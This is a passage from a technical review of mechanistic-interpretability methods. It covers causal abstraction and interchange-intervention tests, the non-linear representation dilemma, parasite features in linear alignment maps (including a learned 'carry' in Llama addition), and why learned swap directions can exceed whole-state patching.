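- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
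- The network answers every input correctly.

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, even though ReLU discards negative values. They also found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs to a trained equality network. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, although this seems to be rare.

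The proof constructs the map one layer at a time:

1. Assign a coordinate to each variable that belongs in this layer.
2. Give each activation that the network can reach before a swap in this layer its own number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole activation.
3. Consider a swap. The swapped coordinate now identifies the source and the spare coordinates identify the base, so together they determine what the algorithm would answer.
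4. Find an unused activation from which the rest of the network gives that answer, and let the inverse map send the swapped coordinates there.

Step 4 never runs out of activations. A small enough change to an activation leaves the answer the same, so each answer has a region of uncountably many activations, while there are only countably many possible swaps.

The two-unit AND network is small enough to carry this out. In one odd algorithm for the task, V records whether the two inputs are equal, and the final step outputs "V and the first input". If the four possible inputs are numbered 1 to 4, the map can send the activation for input i to the pair (i, i). Swapping the first coordinate from source j into base i then gives (j, i), and there are twelve such pairs with j ≠ i. The inverse map can send each of these twelve to a different unused point, with h1 + h2 above 1.8 if the algorithm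 outputs true and below 1.8 if it outputs false. IIA is then 16/16.

For example, let the base be (1, 0) and the source (0, 0). The source's inputs are equal, so V becomes true, and the algorithm outputs true. The inverse map can send this mixed pair to h1 = h2 = 1, and the network also outputs true. No rotation could achieve this, because swapping along a single direction raises h1 + h2 to at most 1.35, and swapping the whole state gives the source's output, which is false.

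The network contributes only four distinct activations and a threshold. The algorithm is in the list of twelve destinations. If we left one pair off the list, the construction would not determine its answer, so Sutter and colleagues describe the theorem as a form of extreme overfitting. The construction also encodes everything about an activation in one number, which would require enormous precision for a large model. The theorem therefore establishes that a perfect map exists, but not that training could find it.

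### Flexible maps in practice

To see what training does find, Sutter and colleagues used reversible residual networks, or RevNets. Each layer of a RevNet splits its input into two halves, x1 and x2, and computes

y1 = x1 + F(x2)
y2 = x2 + G(y1)

where F and G are small trained networks. Subtracting G(y1) from y2 recovers x2, and subtracting F(x2) from y1 then recovers x1, so the map is invertible however complicated F and G are.

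A ten-layer RevNet scored nearly 100% for the two equality variables in every layer of a trained equality network, including the third, where rotations fail. The most complex RevNet exceeded 80% in the first layer of an untrained equality network.

The hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, even though the information was present. A RevNet could fit more than 99% of 1,000 training examples, but with 1.28 million it could not get above 55% even on the training data. The network had made the relevant differences small. In the first layer, the closest activations with the same equality values were about 20 times closer together than the closest activations with different values. Tests with a flexible map of limited size can therefore still reject a hypothesis, but the rejection may depend on the size of the map.

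Sutter and colleagues also tested the task with two names on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their hypothesised variable was whether the person giving the object is named first or second, and they swapped half the dimensions at a middle layer. Only the two larger models learn this task, yet a RevNet reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. This goes further than the result with a random MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, where the rest of the model was trained.

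Strictly speaking, none of these untrained networks implements the algorithm, because causal abstraction also requires the two to match on runs without swaps. When the base and source are the same input, the network gives its usual answer, which in an untrained equality network is wrong half the time. Randomly drawn pairs almost never repeat an input, so this failure barely lowers IIA. Reporting ordinary accuracy alongside IIA, as Sutter and colleagues do, exposes it. But when a network can do the task, ordinary accuracy doesn't show which algorithm it uses.

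### Several explanations of one network

Even without flexible maps, more than one explanation can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

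They began with two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables. They found 159 placements with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. They then worked in the opposite direction, first looking for subnetworks that compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85, with an average of 536 consistent ways to label each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates.

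Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates.

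The counts of labelled circuits exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list 24 labellings of one circuit. Some call a second-layer neuron "not A" and others call it "neither A nor B", where A means "the inputs are not both true" and B means "neither input is true". These labels differ only if A is false and B is true, which cannot happen. If we group the labellings by the truth value that each neuron takes on the four possible inputs, the 24 reduce to six.

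Part of the remaining variation comes from forcing each neuron to take one of two values. One first-layer neuron distinguishes inputs with zero, one and two true values, so its label is "not both" or "neither" depending on the threshold. Describing it as a count of true inputs would cover both labels.

Six explanations are still too many to identify the mechanism, and the enumeration left out gates that span several neurons. The problem also extends beyond toy logic tasks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

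Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either. The paper suggests stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out of an explanation. This would help with the 85 subnetworks, because a subnetwork can compute XOR on its own without being the part that the full network relies on. The paper also considers the view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. But two circuits that both predict the network's ordinary answers may predict different results when a neuron fails.

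Work on causal abstraction theory makes the same distinction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under all corresponding interventions does not necessarily determine where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map between a given pair of causal models is not unique.

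### Restricting the map

The simplest response to the theorem is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a network stores each variable in a flat subspace. Using individual neurons also assumes that the variables line up with the network's own axes.

Sutter and colleagues' best evidence for restricting the map comes from two networks that they trained to use different algorithms for the same task, with each algorithm's variables in the second layer. The input was three pairs of objects, and the right answer was true if the objects matched in the middle pair and in at least one other pair. One algorithm computes "first and middle pairs both match" and "middle and last pairs both match", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "middle pair matches" and "first or last pair matches", then checks whether both are true.

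In that layer, linear maps gave a perfect IIA for the algorithm each network had learned. The wrong algorithm scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With RevNets, this difference nearly disappeared, so only the linear test distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one. But the training had placed the variables in fixed groups of neurons, which is the easiest case for a linear map. We can't tell from this experiment how often networks encode variables this way without being trained to.

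*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of maps as part of the larger question of which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. Some features need more than one dimension, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, but a rotation can still isolate the plane that contains the circle. The clearest examples of non-linear encoding are the "onion" representations in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols.

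This is a good reason to try linear maps first on a language model. It is weaker evidence that non-linear variables are rare, because most searches have used linear maps and would have missed them. Linear maps can also be too flexible. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. *Parasite Features* reports that even linear maps can join causally unrelated features.

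Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, while unrestricted maps can find any algorithm. For maps between these extremes, there is no principled way to decide how much added complexity a given gain in IIA justifies.

### Testing on new inputs

If the theorem describes overfitting, testing the map on unseen inputs should expose it. In the main experiments with names, Sutter and colleagues kept training and test sentences separate, but the same names could appear in both. They then repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter Pythia with no names shared between the two sets. The RevNet no longer worked on the untrained model. On the trained model it still aligned perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well.

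This is the strongest evidence that flexible maps can distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't. The result on the untrained network probably depended on memorising how particular names appear in the activations. The test assumes that the network encodes a variable the same way for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, though it doesn't require variables to lie in flat subspaces. If a model stored the order of common names differently from that of rare ones, a correct map for the common names could fail the test.

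Testing on new inputs was not enough to reject the untrained equality network, because IIA still exceeded 80% on fresh random vectors. Equality is a general rule, so a RevNet can learn to check it for any pair of objects as long as the activations preserve them. A map that generalises may therefore have done the computation itself. The misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 Small also kept much of its effect on new names and sentences.

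### Comparing with a random network

Another response is to train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network and measure how much better it does on the trained one. This comparison makes no direct assumption about linearity, but it does assume that the two networks contain similar amounts of information the map can use.

That assumption can fail. With RevNets, the two smallest Pythia models had lower IIA after full training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions, which makes information harder to extract. A random transformer preserves its input well and has learned nothing that interferes with the map. A trained network that scores below a random one may therefore still contain the variable.

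The search can also fail for other reasons. One of five further training runs of the 410-million-parameter model learned the task but gave poor IIA even with a RevNet, probably because the map had not trained well. When the researchers trained a map on the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the loss stayed flat for about 2,000 steps and then suddenly dropped, so someone who stopped during the plateau would have reported that no alignment existed.

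The complexity of the map needed for a high IIA distinguishes the trained model from the untrained one, even though the best attainable IIA does not. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet achieved almost perfect alignment at every stage, including before training. RevNets with one or two layers did so only later in training, and the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy.

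Researchers who study probes have long faced the same trade-off. Their remedies include control tasks, like those in CausalGym, and penalties for a probe's complexity. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to trust the linear maps here but say they cannot justify this formally. Preferring the simplest map assumes that a network's own variables become easy to read as it learns. In networks trained normally on the three-pair task, the IIA of linear maps for the first algorithm rose in the last two layers and then fell, while that of RevNets stayed nearly perfect. The networks may have moved the variables into a non-linear code or stopped using that algorithm, and we cannot determine which from IIA alone.

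## Carrying in two-digit addition: a learned map that joins two unrelated directions

Requiring the alignment map to be linear rules out the constructions that let a non-linear map fit any algorithm, but a linear map can still create a mechanism that the network lacks. The clearest case comes from the school method for adding two-digit numbers. In 27 + 64, the ones digits sum to 11, so we write 1 and carry 1 to the tens, which gives 91. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested in *MIB* whether language models have a variable for the carry. If they do, copying its value from the prompt 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

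Rotations did badly on the carry. DAS reached an IIA of 65% at its best layer in Llama 3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma 2 2B. A swap that did nothing would score about 25%, because half the test pairs have a random source, and about half of those leave the carry unchanged. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it non-linearly. Arad and colleagues report that one of the DAS variants that beat plain DAS on the city facts also reached only 65% here.

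Denis Sutter, Qing Yao, Sasha Boguraev and colleagues then got the swap to work in Llama by applying a 2×2 linear map after the rotation. In *Parasite Features*, they argue that this still did not reveal a carry variable, because the map joined a direction that separates the inputs to another that changes the output, and Llama does not connect the two when it adds.

### Reading along one direction and writing along another

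A swap along one rotated coordinate uses the same unit vector twice, once to measure how the two inputs differ and once to change the base. An invertible linear map Φ can use two different vectors:

h_new = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w

Here r is the first row of Φ and w is the first column of its inverse. The only general constraint on them is that r · w = 1, but if Φ is a rotation, r and w are equal.

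Sutter, Yao and colleagues call a direction discriminative if the activations of two classes of input lie on opposite sides along it, and steering if moving far enough along it changes the output predictably. A parasite feature reads from a discriminative direction and writes to a steering direction that operates independently of the first in the network.

The introductory example is a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Adding a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, with no outgoing weights, does not change the model's behavior. We write g for this neuron's activation and n for the position along the direction that controls the verb. The verb is plural when n is above 0.

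Suppose n is −0.5 for every singular subject. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, the states (g, n) are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Swapping along the 45-degree direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural. Swapping the neuron alone gives (1, −0.5), the ordinary state for "the woman", so the verb stays singular.

If n were −3 for singular subjects, the same rotation would raise it only to −2, and the verb would not change. A linear map can do more. Let its coordinates be

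y1 = g
y2 = n − 2g

Swapping y1 changes g from −1 to 1 while y2 stays at −1, so n has to rise from −3 to 1, which makes the verb plural. Because of how y2 is defined, the swap creates a connection between gender and verb number that the model doesn't have.

### The conditions for a parasite feature

The paper proves that such a map exists under three conditions. Suppose the hypothesised algorithm has one true-or-false variable, and let d and t be vectors of length 1.

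1. Steering: the network gives the output for "true" whenever h · t > δ_steer, and the output for "false" whenever h · t < −δ_steer.
2. Discrimination: h · d > δ_disc for every input on which the variable is true, and h · d < −δ_disc for every input on which it is false.
3. Separation: d and t are not parallel, and

gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc)

In the third condition, max is the largest value of |h · t| on any input, and gap is the smallest distance between any |h · t| and δ_steer. The spread is the largest difference along d between two inputs of the same class. Both thresholds must be positive.

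The proof builds the map directly. With ρ = d · t, it sets

r = d
w = (1 − λρ) d + λt

A swap then moves the base along t by κ times the difference between the inputs along d, where κ = ρ + λ(1 − ρ²). Since λ is free, κ can take any value. It must be large enough that a swap between classes moves every base across the threshold, and small enough that a swap within a class leaves the base on the same side. The third condition guarantees that such a κ exists.

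In the gender example with n at −3, let the neuron vary between 1 and 1.4 in size, and let δ_steer be 0.5. The spread is then 0.4, the gap is 2.5 and max is 3. Any κ between 1.75 and 6.25 works, so the map above, which has a κ of 2, works.

The proof also assumes that the network already gives the algorithm's answer without any intervention, a premise missing from the theorem's statement. The untrained equality networks did not meet this premise. The gender example does not meet it either, because for "the woman" the made-up algorithm gives a plural verb and the model gives a singular one. The argument holds without the premise for pairs from opposite classes.

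A version of the theorem for rotations has stricter conditions, because a rotation cannot amplify. Its first axis is an even mix of the two directions, (d + t)/‖d + t‖, and a swap moves the base along t by

½ (difference along d + difference along t)

(The published proof uses d − t, which moves the state the wrong way; changing the sign fixes this.) The classes must now be far enough apart that δ_disc > max + δ_steer, and the spreads along d and t must add up to less than twice the gap. A rotation can therefore join an input difference that is large in the activations to an output that is easy to move, but not the reverse.

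### Making gender control the verb

In Pythia 1B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues tried to make the gender of a singular subject control whether the next verb is singular or plural. The model is competent at English agreement, in which gender doesn't affect the verb's number. They trained maps at the subject's last token on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others, using CausalGym's measure of the shift in log odds. For pairs with the same gender, they trained the map to leave the odds unchanged, which avoids the problem with the theorem's missing premise but also means the swaps do not test the full algorithm.

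The map with the linear step had strong effects across layers and worked best at layer 4. Rotations had some effect but were less consistent. Results for two other models, at a selection of layers, show that the advantage of the linear step is not universal:

| Layer | GPT-2 Medium, rotation | GPT-2 Medium, with linear step | Qwen2-1.5B, rotation | Qwen2-1.5B, with linear step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
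| 1 | 2.53 | 2.46 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 1.65 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.56 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 2.83 |
| 14 | 2.31 | 1.08 | 1.80 | 2.55 |
| 17 | 1.44 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 2.19 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 1.66 | 2.06 |
| 23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 1.70 |

A shift of 2.83 multiplies the odds of the intended verb form over the other by about 17. That may still not be enough to change which form is more likely, and the table does not show how often it was.

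At layer 14 of GPT-2 Medium, the more flexible map did less than half as well as the rotation. The flexible map reduces to a plain rotation when its linear step changes nothing, so it could have matched that score, and its training must have gone wrong. More importantly, the rotation's best shift in this model, 2.53, multiplies the odds by more than 12. Plain DAS can therefore find a gender-to-number feature even though nobody believes the model has one.

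In a further experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to name the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to make the topic (entertainment or food) control the answer. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, swaps between topics made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. Testing on new words had revealed the problem with the flexible maps on an untrained Pythia, but it did not reveal the problem with this map. The distinction between food and entertainment and the direction that changes the sentiment are both real and general, but the link between them is spurious.

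### A carry that adds any number

For addition, the researchers trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000 others, at the last token of prompts such as "The sum of 27 and 64 is". A rotation with one swapped coordinate again failed to capture the carry consistently. The map with the linear step succeeded in many layers and did best at layer 20.

They then kept the same layer but changed the target so that a difference in the carry had to change the answer by n instead of 10. No method of addition uses a carry from the ones column to add 3 or 7 to the result, but the trained map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every n from 1 to 9. The method would therefore have succeeded with 10 even without a carry variable, so its success there is very weak evidence for one and is not evidence against one.

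*Parasite Features* describes the maps with the linear step as only marginally more expressive than rotations. That is true of the 2×2 matrix but understates how much the swap changes. A single rotated direction in Llama has 4,095 free parameters. The linear step can produce any pair of reading and writing directions, which together have 8,190. The comparison also doesn't show whether a rotation with more swapped coordinates would do better, though the 65% in *MIB* is not encouraging.

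### Mapping the outputs over two dimensions

Because the linear step acts on only two coordinates, the network's behavior can be plotted across their plane. For each point in the plane, the researchers moved a randomly chosen test prompt's activation to that point and recorded how the output changed. For addition, they recorded the new answer minus the old one. For agreement, they recorded how far the log probabilities shifted from singular to plural verbs.

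In both parasitic cases, the two classes of ordinary prompts are separated along one diagonal, within a region where the output does not change. The output does change in the regions on either side, along the other diagonal.

To see how the swap depends on this layout, suppose prompts without a carry lie at (−1, 1) and prompts with a carry lie at (1, −1). Copying only the first coordinate from a carry prompt moves a no-carry prompt to (1, 1), where neither class lies, and raises its answer by 10. The opposite swap moves a carry prompt to (−1, −1) and lowers its answer by 10. Copying both coordinates would move the no-carry prompt to (1, −1), where the carry prompts are, and leave its answer unchanged. If the plane represented a carry that Llama used, copying both coordinates should have had the largest effect.

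For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of map on true number agreement in Pythia, where it shifted the log odds by 4.3 at layer 2. In this case, ordinary singular prompts already lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts lie in the region that produces plural verbs. Moving a prompt from one region to the other changes the verb as it should.

The paper treats the right angle between the two directions as a sign of parasitism. However, the linear step stretches and skews the plane, so a right angle in the picture may not be a right angle in the residual stream. The better test is whether ordinary prompts of the two classes lie in different output regions, because that does not depend on the choice of axes.

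The null-space test from the name experiment would not be enough here, because a parasite's discriminative direction can affect the output in other ways. For instance, gender determines whether a model continues with "he" or "she". The steering direction can also vary on ordinary inputs, unlike a dormant one. The earlier illusion is the special case in which the discriminative direction is disconnected and the steering direction is dormant.

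### Removing the subspace

A successful swap shows that a subspace is sufficient to control an output. To test whether it is also necessary, one can remove it (ablation) and check what the network can still do. At layer 20, the researchers deleted the plane their map had learned and let Llama finish each sum.

| Removed at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The learned plane | 98.8% |
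| A random plane, average of ten | 99.12% |

Emptying this plane lowered Llama's accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points. If Llama read the carry from this plane, emptying it would have given every problem the same carry, and roughly half the answers should have been wrong. The drop was slightly larger than for random planes, where the standard deviation was 0.13 points, so the plane may have a small effect.

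As the paper acknowledges, language models can compensate for an ablated component, so a small loss does not prove that the component was unused. But compensation would also have to explain the swaps. A second copy of the carry would have to take over when the plane is empty but not when it holds the wrong value. This is possible, since an empty plane and a wrong value are different disturbances, but it is more complicated than the parasite account.

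The same test cannot be run on the gender feature, because Pythia never made verbs agree with gender and so has no such ability to remove. For that feature, the argument relies on the two facts being independent in English. The paper defines independence only informally, and the criterion is less useful for addition, where the carry and the tens digit of the answer are related by definition.

### How Llama adds

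*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) gives a fuller account of addition in the same model. It identifies 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP that compute sums. These neurons fall into groups that respond periodically, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group places the sum on a circle, so the period-10 group represents 91 by its remainder when divided by 10, which is 1.

Setting these 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer's MLP lowered it only to 86%. Removing the two neurons that track odd and even sums shifted probability towards neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. Ablation can therefore reveal small parts of Llama's addition mechanism when they matter, so it is more informative that removing the parasite's plane did no harm.

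Addition on circles does not need a carry. For 27 + 64, the period-10 circle gives a last digit of 1 and the period-100 circle gives a position near 91, and together they determine the answer. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a related result for three models, which represent each number on a helix and use MLP layers to combine two helices into one for the sum. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Anthropic researchers in which Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to combine a rough size with an exact last digit.

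The timing is also evidence against the learned carry. Feucht and colleagues could swap the finished sum with an IIA of 100% just after layer 18, at the last token. The learned carry works best at layer 20, when Llama has probably already computed the sum, so swapping it is more likely to edit a finished answer than to change a step in the calculation. The two papers used differently worded prompts, so the layers may not correspond exactly.

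Results in other models are mixed. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B with linear probes but could not control them. Boundless DAS produced the whole predicted answer for 8 of 64 test pairs in the final model and 1 of 64 in an earlier checkpoint. The carry that probes read may be only a by-product of the digits, which is enough for a direction to be discriminative.

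The carry might also have the wrong form for an on/off variable. In Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found that activations vary smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the digit sums of the columns to the right. The true carry is Φ rounded down, and the model's errors cluster where Φ is close to a whole number. If Llama has something similar, neither a rotation nor a linear map trained to swap a single bit would describe it well. *Parasite Features* likewise allows that a real carry could exist in a non-linear form alongside the parasite.

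Transformers can learn an explicit carry when training encourages one. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on multiplication, with spaces between the output digits, encodes the incoming carry at each space. Training the same linear map on that model, and then removing the plane it finds, would show what results these tests give when a model does encode a carry.

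## Learned directions that change the output more than the whole state does

Gender does not control verb number in Pythia, so copying the whole internal state at the subject from a prompt about a woman into one about a man should leave the verb singular, even where swapping only a learned direction makes it plural. Whole-state patching is a useful reference for learned swaps because it transfers everything the network has computed at a site and involves no training. Benchmarks often list it as a baseline, but learned swaps regularly score higher, which is odd because a learned direction is only part of the state.

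On CausalGym's grammatical tasks, Arora and colleagues took each method's best position in the sentence at each layer and averaged the shift in log odds over layers. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia, swapping a single DAS direction produced an average shift of 3.94, compared with 1.40 for swapping the whole state. Across the nine model sizes, the median ratio of DAS's score to the whole state's ranged from 2.1 to 3.1. Similarly, Curt Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that swapping a DAS direction that tracks sentiment, at every token of one layer of Pythia 1.4B, had 109.8% of the effect of replacing the prompt. Copying the layer's entire output has exactly 100% of that effect, because everything after the layer depends only on that output.

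Tanyel and Ayvaz worked out when a part can exceed the whole and tested how much of the excess comes from the training objective.

### Adding up the parts

Let z be the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer, and let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the two states at the site. Let w be the gradient of z, which measures how fast z rises as the state moves in each direction. Swapping along a unit vector d adds (d · Δ)d to the base state. To first order, meaning that z changes in a straight line over this distance,

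effect of d = (w · d)(d · Δ)
effect of the whole state = w · Δ

For a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, d₂ and so on, the effects add up:

Σ (w · d_i)(d_i · Δ) = w · Δ

The left side is the dot product of w and Δ written in the new coordinates. So one direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the effects of the other directions sum to a negative number.

The largest possible effect depends on the angle θ between w and Δ. If d lies in their plane at an angle φ from Δ,

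effect of d = |w||Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½|w||Δ|(cos θ + cos(2φ − θ))

This is largest when d lies halfway between w and Δ, where it equals

½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|)

The maximum equals the effect of the whole state only if w and Δ point the same way. If they are perpendicular, the whole state has no effect, but the direction halfway between them has an effect of ½|w||Δ|.

The three-unit network from the name experiment has output weights w = (0, 2, 1). Its state changes by Δ = (4, 0, 4) from base input 1 to source input 5. The network is linear, so the formulas are exact.

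| What is swapped | Change in output |
|---|---|
| All three units | 4 |
| Third unit | 4 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction of Δ | 4 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, the illusory direction | 4 |
| (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), halfway between w and Δ | 8.3 |
| The plane perpendicular to that direction | −4.3 |

Swapping along the best direction raises the output by 8.3 to 9.3, while the source's output is only 5. About 5.1 of that increase comes from the second unit, which is 0 on every real input but rises to 2.5 under the swap. Swapping the perpendicular plane lowers that unit by the same amount, which accounts for most of the resulting drop in output. This can happen without any opposing mechanism in the network.

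The illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so we can't detect it from the size of its effect. We can detect it only if we treat the first two units as a separate component, because Δ and w are perpendicular there, at (4, 0) and (0, 2).

A trained direction has to serve many pairs of inputs at once. If w points the same way for every pair and θ is its angle to the average change in the state,

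largest effect / effect of the whole state = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The best single direction changes the output 1.5 times as much as the whole state does when the angle between w and Δ is 60 degrees, and 3.4 times as much at 80 degrees. If the pairs need different directions, the best single direction can have a smaller effect than the whole state. For example, if w and Δ both lie along the first axis for one pair and along the second axis for another, and the whole state has the same effect on both pairs, a single direction achieves at most half of the whole state's average effect.

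### What the training objective rewards

The network and the inputs set the range of effects a direction can have, and the training objective determines where in that range a learned direction falls. Tanyel and Ayvaz distinguish three kinds of objective.

Cross-entropy, the usual DAS loss, is close to an effect-seeking objective, which always rewards a larger effect. Suppose the model assigns 70% probability to the right answer on the source prompt. Copying the whole last state reproduces that 70%, for a loss of 0.36. A direction that raises the probability to 95% has a loss of only 0.05, so training favors that direction, even though it produces a higher probability than the source prompt itself does.

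A target-aimed objective is lowest when the swap has a chosen effect. An example is the squared error (e − T)², where e is the effect of the swap and T is the true effect, which is how much z changes when the source prompt replaces the base prompt.

A representation-only objective doesn't measure the effect of the swap. Linear probes and the difference between class averages are methods of this kind. If every pair changes the state along the same line, the difference between averages lies along Δ, and the table shows that swapping along Δ has the same effect as copying the whole state.

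### Changing only the loss

The cleanest test uses the last state, which is the residual stream at the final token after the last layer. Copying this state gives exactly T. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions on this state in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using 90 tasks from CausalGym, RAVEL, the task with two names and other published sources. For each objective, they started training from the same three random directions.

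When trained with cross-entropy, DAS exceeded T in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of model and task where some direction could do so. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When it was trained with squared error, the median distance between its effect and T was 3%.

In 27 of the 28 exceptions, where cross-entropy did not exceed T, the base's answer was "ever", which the models gave a probability of about 0.5% or less. Cross-entropy falls as the probability of the source's answer rises. Making an already improbable base answer less likely barely raises that probability, although it would greatly increase the log odds.

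The angle between w and the average change in the state also predicted the largest effect before any training. On tasks with two possible answers, the median error was 2.1% to 5.6% per model, excluding Gemma 2, which limits the size of its final logits. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum effect of about 3.3 times T. In the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the largest effect relative to T grew by 24% to 41% from the smallest to the largest of three model sizes.

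Testing on new inputs does not remove the excess. On RAVEL's test prompts, cross-entropy DAS still exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where this was possible. A direction that overshoots in the same way for every city will also overshoot for a new city. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences used a different grammatical construction, but mostly because no single direction tested there could exceed T by a clear margin.

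Interchange intervention accuracy partly hides the excess. It measures only which answer scores highest, so two directions that both flip every answer get the same accuracy even if one has three times the effect. At the last state, the median accuracy per model was 0.96–1.00 for directions trained with cross-entropy, 0.93–0.97 for the whole state, and 0.86–0.94 for directions trained with squared error. A researcher who chose a loss by accuracy would therefore choose cross-entropy, even though its directions change the output more than the whole state does.

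### Earlier layers and attention

Copying the whole state at one token in an earlier layer usually has only part of the effect T, because later layers also read the other tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore compared DAS with G, the measured effect of whole-state patching at the same site. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites they compared in the six smallest models.

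Patching a single site may understate its role if the information is spread over two places. The paper therefore also measured how much the site adds when one other part of the sentence is patched at the same layer, and used the larger value as the reference. Between 51% and 64% of DAS's summed effect still exceeded this stronger reference. At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant positive effect where whole-state patching had none, even by this measure. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

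Changing the loss from cross-entropy to squared error helped here only when the target was G. With T as the target, the squared-error result exceeded G by a median of 0.09 T, almost as much as with cross-entropy. With G as the target, the result was close to G, but training with that loss pushes it there, so untrained directions are better evidence. Outside the task with names, swapping along the difference of class averages gave 0.88 times the summed effect of the whole state, and swapping along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Swapping along the direction halfway between the two gave 2.11 times. This direction was untrained, so the excess comes from the choice of direction, and training with cross-entropy is one way to find such a direction.

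Much of the excess within the network involves attention. A head scores each earlier token and turns the scores into weights, and a swap changes a score by the same algebra as it changes z. If a is the gradient of the score, copying the whole state changes the score by a · Δ, while a swap along a learned direction can raise it by up to ½(a · Δ + |a||Δ|). A token that receives 1% of a head's attention needs its score to rise by about 4.6 to receive half, and a learned direction can produce that rise even where a · Δ is zero.

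To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the swaps while holding all later attention weights at their values from the base run. This removed 58% of DAS's summed excess over G, but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching. The experiment is stronger evidence than the algebra, which covers only the first layer that reads the altered token. In their main example, the attention rose mostly in later layers. Simple quantities, such as the size of the change in the state, also predicted where attention would matter at least as well as the formula did.

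### The two published results again

Among the methods ranked in CausalGym, DAS changed the output more than whole-state patching did in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740. In six models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the amount by which DAS exceeded whole-state patching at the positions DAS had chosen accounted for its entire lead, so the lead did not come from finding better positions in the sentence.

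They also found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences, so it reads the wrong token when the two sentences differ in length, which can happen in 19 of the tasks. After they corrected this for the five smallest models, the difference of averages rose from 58–78% of the whole state's score to 96–98%, and probes reached 96–100%. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as the whole state. So the simpler methods transfer about as much as the whole state does at these sites, and they rank below DAS mostly because they don't overshoot it.

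CausalGym's own control tasks support the same conclusion. After adjusting for these tasks, Arora and colleagues report scores of 1.84 for DAS and 1.58 for the whole state in the 14-million-parameter model. In models with 70 million parameters or more, DAS's adjusted score was no higher than the whole state's on the median task.

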